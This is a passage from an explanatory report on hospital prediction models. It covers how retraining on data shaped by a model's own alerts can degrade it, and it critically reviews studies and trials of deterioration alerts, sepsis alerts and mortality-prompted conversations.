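the average outcome when staff receive the first model's scores and act on them. The hospital then removes the first model and installs the second. The second model's predictions were right only while staff were acting on the first one, so removing the first makes them wrong.

One of their examples is a score for emergency hospital admissions, similar in purpose to the one Wales tested. Suppose the score shows that a drug raises the risk, and GPs take patients off it. If developers then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and later admissions, the drug will look safer than it is. A similar mistake is possible with influenza vaccination. A successful campaign lowers the number of cases, and someone who looks only at the latest figures could conclude that people no longer need the vaccine.

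With repeated updating, each prediction depends on the one before:

new prediction = h(old prediction).

Here h gives the risk that results when doctors act on a prediction. Liley and colleagues assume that higher predictions lead to more treatment and that treatment lowers risk, so a higher old prediction always leads to a lower new one. The new prediction then equals the old one at exactly one value. Whether the predictions reach that value depends on how steeply h falls.

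If h falls by one percentage point or more for each one-point rise in the prediction near that value, the predictions end up alternating between two values instead of settling. The invented hospital's predictions alternate in a similar way because its threshold switches treatment fully on or off. The model predicts 40%, then 15%, then 40% again, and annual deaths alternate between 125 and 250.

If doctors respond more gradually, the predictions can settle, though not necessarily anywhere good. Suppose that doctors in the same hospital give high-risk patients more intensive treatment the higher the prediction, so that

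actual risk = 40% − 0.625 × predicted risk.

When the model predicts a 40% risk of death, the actual risk is 15%, as before. The retrained model then predicts 15%, so doctors treat less intensively and 31% die. Later models predict 31%, 21%, 27% and 23%, gradually approaching 24.6%. At that value the model is perfectly calibrated, and further retraining doesn't change it. But about 123 of the 500 high-risk patients die each year, compared with 75 if doctors had kept acting on the original, miscalibrated prediction of 40%.

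This is a case of what Perdomo and colleagues (2020) called performative prediction, in which a prediction influences the outcome it is meant to predict. According to Liley and colleagues, Perdomo's team distinguished two goals. A model is stable if it is the best fit to the outcomes that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better once the effects of using each model are included. If "better" means more accurate, neither goal guarantees the best result for patients, because some bad outcomes are very easy to predict. For example, the hospital that withdrew life support from everyone with a low predicted chance of recovery would have had perfectly accurate forecasts.

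Liley and colleagues also prove that a better fitting method can produce worse performance. A hospital might switch to a method that would be more accurate if nobody acted on the scores, and still see accuracy fall because staff do. Managers could then reject an improvement for the wrong reason.

These results are for a simplified setting in which each round involves new patients, doctors always respond to a given score in the same way, and developers use only the latest data. In practice, developers may combine several years of data, which delays the problem without removing it. Suppose the invented hospital retrains its model every year on one year of records from before the alerts and all the records since. After one year of alerts, the model predicts a risk of 27.5% for the high-risk patients, so treatment continues. After five years, the prediction is 19.2%, which is below the threshold,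 so treatment stops. By then, few people may remember that the oldest records predate the alerts.

### A simulation with intensive care records

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated these effects using the records of 130,000 patients at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, also worked on the Michigan test of the Epic sepsis model.

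The researchers started with the patients' real outcomes and changed some to imitate the effect of a working model. For example, when a model correctly predicted deaths, the simulation changed a share of them, ranging from 0 to 75%, to survivals, as if the alerts had saved those patients. The researchers always set the alert threshold so that the model caught 90% of the deaths, then measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged.

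In the first scenario, the researchers divided the Boston data into ten periods and retrained a model of death in intensive care after each one. In the second, the New York hospitals used a model to prevent acute kidney injury and later built another to predict death. Kidney injury can lead to death, so preventing it also changed the data for the second model. Of the 1,074 deaths in that model's training data, 404 came within 72 hours of a kidney injury. The simulation changed 18 of these deaths to survivals when 5% of correct alerts worked, and 185 when 50% did.

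| Scenario | Correct alerts that work | AUROC | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining a mortality model once | 5% | 0.82 to 0.74 | 0.44 to 0.27 |
| New mortality model after a kidney model | 5% | little change | 0.63 to 0.58 |
| New mortality model after a kidney model | 50% | 0.86 to 0.83 | 0.63 to 0.54 |

Each pair of figures compares a model that had no effect on patients with one that did. In the first row, the share of survivors with a false alarm rises from 56% to 73%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, consistent with the invented example.

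In the third scenario, hospitals used several models at once. Staff who act on one prediction change the patient's condition, so the other predictions for that patient may no longer apply. According to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting*, a report on the published version of the study, using models for kidney injury and death together reduced the accuracy of each by 1% to 28%. This result depends heavily on the simulation's assumption that acting on one prediction invalidates all the others, although many treatments would leave the other risks much the same.

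The loss in the first row is surprisingly large for alerts that save only one in twenty of the patients they correctly flag. Part of it probably comes from what the researchers call neglect. They assumed that staff would pay less attention to patients with low scores, so in the simulation they changed 1% of the survivors who had correctly been given low scores to deaths.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 intensive care patients, 100 die. A model that flags 90 of them and has a specificity of 0.44 correctly rates 396 of the survivors as low risk. If 5% of the correct alerts prevent a death, 4 or 5 of the flagged patients survive. If neglect kills 1% of the 396 patients rated as low risk, there are about 4 new deaths, and the model misses 14 deaths instead of 10. To catch 90% of deaths again, the researchers have to lower the threshold a long way, which flags many more survivors.

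The study's other figures fit this explanation. Average specificity over all the rounds of retraining fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when the share of working alerts rose from zero to 5%, but only to 0.41 when the share rose to 50%. Neglect does not increase with the share of alerts that work, so neglect could account for much of the first drop. Neglect is a reasonable worry, but the 1% figure is an assumption, and successful alerts alone may damage a retrained model less than the headline results suggest.

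### Recording what staff did

Developers could avoid this problem if they knew which patients staff had treated because of an alert. Vaid and colleagues tried two simple corrections. One added an input showing whether staff had acted on a patient's prediction, and the other removed patients from the training data if staff had done so. In the retraining scenario, the corrections mostly restored the AUPRC, one measure of accuracy, but not specificity. In the scenario with two models, they helped somewhat when few alerts worked and made no noticeable difference when many did.

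Removing the treated patients gives the right risk only if doctors chose whom to treat at random. Leaving out patients whose doctors withdrew life support has the same weakness. If doctors at the invented hospital acted on every alert, removing the treated patients would also leave no high-risk patients to learn from.

Lenert's team had proposed including interventions in the model, and warned that refitting is not always the best response to a loss of accuracy. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues replied in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims of their own success* (2019). They agreed about the problem but argued that adding treatments as inputs is not enough. They said that alerts meant to prompt treatment need causal methods to predict what would happen to a patient with and without that treatment.

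The reply also criticised updating a model in occasional batches, because a hospital may not notice a fault until long after it begins. Continuous updating would be quicker, but it would help only if combined with causal methods. Without them, the invented hospital would withdraw its treatment sooner.

All these methods need a record of what staff did after each prediction. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking the patients whom predictions affect. This is easiest from the first day. If nobody records why a patient received extra care, researchers may later be unable to tell a low-risk patient from a high-risk one whom an alert saved, and every future model will be trained on the same records.

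### Hold-out groups

Liley and colleagues suggest a more direct solution, which is to withhold scores from a randomly chosen group of patients. Developers can retrain the model on this group alone, because no prediction influenced their care. The group also works as the control arm of a continuous trial, so the hospital can see whether the alerts still help.

Patients in the hold-out group lose any benefit of the alerts. If the invented hospital held out 10% of its patients, about 50 of them would be high-risk, and 20 of those would die instead of 7 or 8, which is about 12 additional deaths a year. In return, the hospital would learn that the untreated risk was between roughly 26% and 54%, and so still above the threshold. Without a hold-out, the mistaken retraining would lead to 125 additional deaths in a single year.

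That comparison makes the hold-out look better than it is, since the hospital could also avoid the mistake by not retraining. Few doctors would accept a dozen deaths a year to keep a model up to date if they knew that the alerts worked. The case for a hold-out is much stronger when a model is new and nobody knows whether its alerts help, which is true of many of the tools in earlier sections. Patients in the hold-out group would still get ordinary care, and doctors could treat them for any reason other than the score. A hospital could keep the group small, use it only for short periods, or end it once the benefit was clear.

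Liley and colleagues also discuss keeping the score fixed and adjusting the treatment. The invented hospital could keep its original model, with the 40% predictions, and state in its protocol who gets treated. It would then have to check periodically whether the underlying risks had changed. This works best if the hospital controls and records the treatment closely.

### Monitoring and regulation

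Van Calster and colleagues recommend that hospitals test a model locally before they use it and consider monitoring its performance afterwards. Monitoring accuracy alone is not enough when a model triggers treatment. At the invented hospital, the model's AUROC was lowest in the year when the fewest patients died. If the hospital had also tracked deaths, the number of alerts and the share of high-risk patients who got the treatment, it would have seen all three change together when it started using the retrained model.

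Deaths can also change for reasons unrelated to the model, as kidney injuries fell in the VA, so staff would still need a comparison group to find out whether the model caused the change.

Regulators face a similar problem in deciding which updates to allow. When Liley and colleagues wrote their paper, European rules covered only fixed scores, so an updated score counted as a new tool and its developer would have to show separately that it worked. This is expensive but could catch a harmful update before it reached patients. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting developers update their models if they had a plan for monitoring performance. Liley and colleagues thought this approach could be seriously flawed. A developer who monitored only the AUROC would have flagged the invented hospital's original model and approved the retrained one.

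## Deterioration alerts and mortality flags tested in practice

To test whether acting on a model's predictions helps patients, some researchers have compared outcomes with and without the predictions. The results are more encouraging than those for many tools in earlier sections. At several hospital groups, deaths fell after staff began responding to alerts about deteriorating patients. In two randomised trials, fewer patients died when their care teams received warnings, though other trials found no difference.

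### The Epic Deterioration Index at 11 hospitals

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, the same score that triggers Stanford's alert. In 2023 it began checking the score at its main hospital. Becker's Hospital Review reports that staff looked at how often alerts fired and whether they fired for the right patients, found them too sensitive, and made adjustments. They also chose to send the alerts to the rapid response team instead of the patient's doctor or nurse.

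When a patient's score reaches about 60, the software sends an alert to the phones of the team on duty. It sends none if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours, according to Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*.

Thomas Nahass, an intensive care doctor, and his colleagues studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals and published the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that 23.1% of those treated before the AI tool was introduced died in hospital, compared with 18.6% of those treated afterwards.

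The raw figures amount to a 24% fall in the odds of death. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the fall was 18% (an odds ratio of 0.82), so about a quarter of the apparent improvement seems to have come from the later patients being at lower risk. An odds ratio of 0.82 would lower the original death rate to 19.8%, a drop of 3.3 percentage points instead of 4.5, or one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients.

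### Could something else explain the fall in deaths?

This was a before-after study, so anything else that improved at the hospitals could have contributed. The best evidence against a general improvement is that adjusted mortality did not change among patients who scored just below the threshold. Better staffing or a milder flu season would probably have helped them too.

This comparison also makes a change in recording a less likely explanation. The score uses nurses' observations, so if training led nurses to record more of them, some moderately ill patients might have newly crossed the threshold. Adding them to the high-risk group would have lowered its death rate without anyone living longer. But it would also have removed the sickest patients from the group below, so the death rate there should have fallen too.

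Other explanations are still possible. Improvements aimed at the sickest patients, such as better training for the rapid response teams, would have helped only the high-risk group. The hospital group was also completing its move to Epic's record system, due to finish in October 2024, and staff may have worked better as they got used to it. The main result counts only deaths in hospital, so it would also improve if more dying patients moved to a hospice.

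The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications. The study can't separate their effects, so a hospital that installed only the alert might not get the same result.

### What the response teams changed

After the change, rapid response teams saw high-risk patients in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Pennic treats this as proof that early visits prevent unnecessary transfers, but it could also mean that the visits had little effect on transfers.

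The benefit is large enough to warrant caution. For every 100 high-risk stays, about 12 more included a team visit and 3.3 fewer ended in death. If the additional visits explained the whole difference in deaths, about one in four would have saved a life, a remarkably high rate for a bedside assessment. Some of the benefit may have come from earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway, and some from the training or from causes unrelated to the programme.

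Gallo and colleagues at Stanford studied the same score with a stronger design, regression discontinuity, in 9,938 patients. Patients just above an alert threshold are much like patients just below it, but only the first group triggers an alert, so any jump in outcomes at the threshold can be used to estimate the alert's effect. The alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

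Stanford counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, while RWJBarnabas increased these calls as its intervention. At Stanford, the alert prompted the patient's own doctor and nurses to meet, and they may then have felt less need to call the rapid response team. The combined outcome, which included these calls, could therefore fall even if patients were no healthier. Mortality is a better measure for judging these programmes because a change in who responds can't directly alter it.

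### Kaiser Permanente's staggered introduction

Kaiser Permanente, a health system that also insures its patients, introduced a similar programme at 19 hospitals in northern California between August 2016 and February 2019. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes the programme's logistic regression, which ran every hour and estimated each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care in the next 12 hours. At the alert threshold of 8% risk, the model caught 49% of deteriorations and produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

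Ward staff did not see the scores. Specially trained nurses at another site checked the patient's record and, if necessary, phoned a rapid response nurse at the hospital. That nurse assessed the patient and contacted the doctor, who could begin urgent treatment, ask for a palliative care consultation, or both.

Because hospitals joined at different times, the researchers compared patients at active hospitals with patients who would have triggered an alert at hospitals still waiting or in the year before the first launch. Of the patients who reached the threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days with the programme running, compared with 20.4% without it. After adjustment for illness, time trends and hospital, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

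This is stronger evidence than a simple before-after study, because a general improvement across Kaiser's hospitals would have shown up at the waiting hospitals too. It is weaker than a stepped-wedge trial, because only the first three hospitals joined in random order, and practical considerations decided the order of the other 16.

Kaiser's researchers also looked for changes in care that might explain the result but found none. Vital-sign checks, treatments and resuscitation decisions were similar in both groups. Patients at active hospitals were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, but that doesn't explain why fewer people died. Escobar acknowledges that a broad change in hospital culture could be responsible. But mortality barely differed among patients who never triggered an alert (relative risk 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02), so any such change must have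 mainly helped the patients with alerts.

### Two sepsis alerts with weaker comparisons

TREWS, a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University, is often cited as proof that alerts save lives. Its developers monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, according to HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* (2022). *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. Among patients the system also flagged as high-risk, the difference was 4.5 points.

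But every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study does not show whether having TREWS improved outcomes. It shows that patients did better when someone responded quickly, and clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, or when sepsis is obvious and easy to treat. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but records rarely show how busy a nurse was. Medical Xpress (2022) notes that several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells such systems.

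The University of California San Diego tested COMPOSER, a neural network for predicting sepsis, in two emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before the alert was introduced with 1,152 from the five months after. Deaths in hospital fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

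The published effect is larger because the researchers compared the 9.5% with a forecast. A statistical model of past trends, seasons and patients' characteristics predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER. The estimated reduction was therefore 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), and more than half of it comes from a predicted rise in deaths that did not occur. Adjusting for season is reasonable because the months studied with COMPOSER ran from December to April. But patients in the two periods were similarly ill when they developed sepsis, so the predicted rise is hard to check. The improvement was significant at only one of the two hospitals.

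After the launch, the share of patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatment rose from 48.3% to 53.4%, and the share who got antibiotics on time rose from 82.8% to 84.6%. The increase in timely antibiotics can't explain much of the estimated benefit, because it amounts to fewer than 2 additional patients in 100. Other patients may have got antibiotics sooner within the allowed period, and more patients in shock received enough fluid.

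| Programme | Compared with | Estimated effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| RWJBarnabas, 11 hospitals | High-risk patients before the launch | Odds 18% lower |
| Kaiser Permanente, 19 hospitals | Similar patients at hospitals still waiting, and earlier patients | Risk 16% lower |
| TREWS, five hospitals | Patients whose alerts got no prompt response | 3.3 points lower |
| COMPOSER, two emergency departments | A forecast based on earlier patients | 1.9 points lower |

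*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found a similar effect for sepsis alerts in general, with an estimated relative risk of death of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). Hospitals that introduce an alert usually train staff and draw attention to sepsis at the same time, so the studies may share a bias that makes their agreement less reassuring.

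### Randomised trials

Randomisation removes most of these doubts. In a trial in Taiwan involving 39 doctors and 15,965 hospital patients, researchers randomly chose which patients' electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) would come with a software analysis. If the software predicted a high risk of death, the doctor got a warning. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that 3.6% of patients in the group with the analysis died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others.

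Most of the benefit was in patients whose electrocardiograms the software classed as high-risk, as would be expected if the warnings caused the improvement. In this group, the warnings reduced the rate of death by 31% (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90). Another review, *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, adds that 0.2% of high-risk patients with warnings died of heart problems, compared with 2.4% without. It also reports that several of the researchers had a financial interest in the system. The same doctors treated both groups and may have applied what they learned from the warnings to everyone, which would make the measured effect too small.

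Rossetti (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, tested CONCERN, which predicts deterioration from what nurses record and how they monitor their patients. The trial randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use CONCERN or continue usual care. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without, or 4 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. This is close to Kaiser's estimate of 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 ward patients. Because the trial randomised units rather than individual patients, chance differences between the units could have affected the result more than the number of admissions suggests.

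CONCERN deliberately uses the kind of information that made the first Epic sepsis model look better than it was. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check the patient more often and write more notes, and a model can learn this pattern. The usefulness of a prediction based on staff's suspicions depends partly on who receives it. It gives the worried nurse no new information, but it can alert a doctor who hasn't seen the patient.

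An early randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, which Escobar describes as rigorous, sent automated alerts to a rapid response team, much as RWJBarnabas later did. Patients went home sooner, but intensive care admissions and deaths in hospital did not change. The trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study and could have missed a moderate effect on deaths.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, a 2025 trial, tested another electrocardiogram tool, designed to find hospital patients whose hearts were pumping weakly. Doctors can confirm this with an ultrasound scan of the heart, but they ordered one for 17.1% of patients with the tool and 17.3% without it. Death rates within 30 days were also almost the same, at 4.3% and 4.5% (hazard ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17). The tool seems to have failed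 because it did not change what doctors did, so even perfect accuracy would not have helped.

| Randomised trial | When deaths were counted | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiogram mortality warnings | Within 90 days | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| CONCERN | In hospital | 0.55% | 0.95% |
| Electrocardiogram tool for weak hearts | Within 30 days | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The randomised evidence on sepsis alerts is thin and mixed. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies, only three of which measured patient outcomes or care. In one of these, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour when staff had the alert, compared with about 60% when they did not. Another trial found no such effect, with new antibiotic orders within three hours for 35.0% of patients with an alert and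 36.7% without one.

Boussina and colleagues mention two more trials with good results. One, with 142 intensive care patients, found fewer deaths. The other tested the Epic sepsis score at a single centre and found that patients whose staff used it spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. Both trials were small, and striking results from small trials often look less impressive when researchers repeat them. The second result is still notable because independent tests had found the Epic score inaccurate.

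### Predicted death as a reason to talk

Many cancer patients die without having discussed with their doctors what they want from treatment, and mortality predictions can also be used to prompt these talks, called serious illness conversations. Manz, Parikh and colleagues tested a way to do this in a stepped-wedge trial at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics (*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, 2020).

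A model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every week, clinicians received an email that compared their number of recorded conversations with their colleagues'. It linked to a list of up to six patients with appointments the following week, those with the highest predicted risks of at least 10%. On the morning of each appointment, the clinician got a text message suggesting a conversation, unless they had opted out for that patient.

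In roughly the first 16 weeks, clinicians recorded a conversation at 15.2% of appointments with high-risk patients when they had the prompts and 3.6% when they did not. After adjustment, the increase was 11.6 percentage points. Conversations also became more common with patients the model had not flagged, so the emails and reminders may have changed clinicians' habits more generally. We can't tell from the trial how much the predictions added, because no clinic got the emails and text messages with a list of patients selected by another method.

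In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) followed the clinics for 40 weeks, covering 20,506 patients.

| | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments with a recorded conversation, high-risk patients | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Appointments with a recorded conversation, other patients | 0.9% | 3.0% |
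| Patients who died having had a recorded conversation | 19.5% | 31.4% |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Enrolled in a hospice before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |

The last four rows cover only patients who died and had suitable records. Of these outcomes, only the use of cancer drugs changed significantly. Stopping these drugs near death can spare patients side effects when the drugs are unlikely to help.

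That result is less certain than it looks. The raw figures give an odds ratio of about 0.70, while the published ratio, adjusted for clinic and time, is 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.57). An adjustment that large is fragile when only 24 patients in the comparison group received the drugs in their last two weeks of life. Every clinic had the prompts from week 17 onwards, so most of the follow-up had no simultaneous control group. The final weeks of follow-up also fell in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The reduction was not statistically significant among the high-risk patients, the group the text messages were about.

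The measure also misses any harm from stopping treatment too early. It counts only drugs given in the last 14 days of life, so a patient who stopped too early and died three weeks later would count as a success. A doctor who sees a patient on a list of people likely to die may become too pessimistic about treatment, which is a milder form of self-fulfilling prediction. There is no sign that this happened in the trial, but it wouldn't show up in the end-of-life figures. Comparing survival between the groups would be a better check.

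The researchers also did not ask patients what they thought, or measure their mood, distress, quality of life or whether they received the care they wanted. In earlier research, such conversations had reduced anxiety and depression. But the Pennsylvania trial counted a conversation when the clinician filed a particular type of note, and the weekly emails compared clinicians on that count. Some of the increase could therefore reflect more notes or hurried conversations, rather than clinicians understanding more patients' wishes.

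### How a modest model can still help

By the end of the follow-up, only 35% of the patients the Pennsylvania model classed as high-risk had died, and 44% of all deaths were among patients it had not classed as high-risk. These errors matter less than they would for a decision about life support, because a patient who lives for years loses little by having discussed their wishes, and one whom the model missed can still discuss them at the next appointment.

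The same reasoning applies to ward alerts. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and that a model flags 100 patients, including 25 of the 50. Treated as a yes-or-no test, the model has an AUROC of about 0.71. If a nurse visits everyone flagged and prevents deterioration in a fifth of those 25, five fewer patients deteriorate. The other 75 flagged patients get a visit they didn't need, and the 25 whom the model missed get the same care as before.

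Suppose a hospital has an equally accurate model for predicting which patients will die whatever doctors do, and withdraws treatment from the 100 it flags. Seventy-five of them might have lived if treatment had continued. A false alarm in the earlier case takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, but here it could lead to a patient's death.

The harm-and-benefit rule for thresholds gives the same answer. Kaiser's threshold of 8% makes sense if catching one deterioration is worth at least 11 or 12 unnecessary reviews, since 1/(1 + 11.5) is 8%. Many doctors would accept that ratio for a review of the record and perhaps a bedside visit, but not for an operation or the removal of a ventilator. A clinician also examines the patient before changing any treatment, and so has a chance to correct the model's mistake.

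A score meant to add care also depends on what care is available. The PRISM score in Wales had similar accuracy and was also meant to bring patients more help, but GPs had few additional services to offer. A response team that can reach a patient within minutes is more useful, especially if it can start treatment or arrange a move to intensive care.

Antibiotics given after a false sepsis alarm can cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. Boussina and colleagues did not measure outcomes for patients who triggered the COMPOSER alert but turned out not to have sepsis, so their estimate covers only patients with sepsis, who could benefit from the alert.

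### Alert fatigue and staff time

Staff who see too many false alarms begin to ignore alerts, a problem called alert fatigue. In a study by Bedoya and colleagues that Escobar cites, a hospital automated a standard early warning score. Nurses found the number of alerts frustrating and largely ignored the score, and neither deaths nor intensive care admissions changed. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

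The programmes with better results generally took care to limit interruptions. COMPOSER labels a case as indeterminate, and does not raise an alarm, if the patient is too unlike those in its training data. Each nurse received fewer than two of its alerts a month on average, and nurses closed only about 6% of the alerts without giving a response. After consulting clinicians, the developers of TREWS made it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, which reduces false alarms but also shortens the warning. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters. Clinicians eventually evaluated 89% of the alerts, and judged that 38% of the patients they evaluated had sepsis.

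Duke University's health system sends a page when a patient's predicted risk is too high, then silences further alerts about that patient for six hours, according to DIHI, its innovation institute. RWJBarnabas has a similar rule, but simulations of silencing for the second Epic sepsis model gave conflicting results.

Kaiser went furthest by keeping the alerts away from ward staff altogether, but its programme needed other nurses to monitor alerts remotely and rapid response nurses on duty around the clock with no regular patients of their own. About 80 of every 1,000 ward patients reached the alert threshold. If the programme's mortality estimate is right, 3 fewer of every 1,000 died, or one death prevented for every 27 patients with an alert. Even at three hours of staff time per patient with an alert, that would be about 80 hours per life saved, so the staffing cost may still be low.

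Time spent on these patients could have meant less care for others. Escobar's team found no increase in deaths among patients without an alert, although those patients went home very slightly later than before. The team also warned that many hospitals may be unable to copy the arrangement, because Kaiser could spread the cost of the remote nurses across 21 hospitals.
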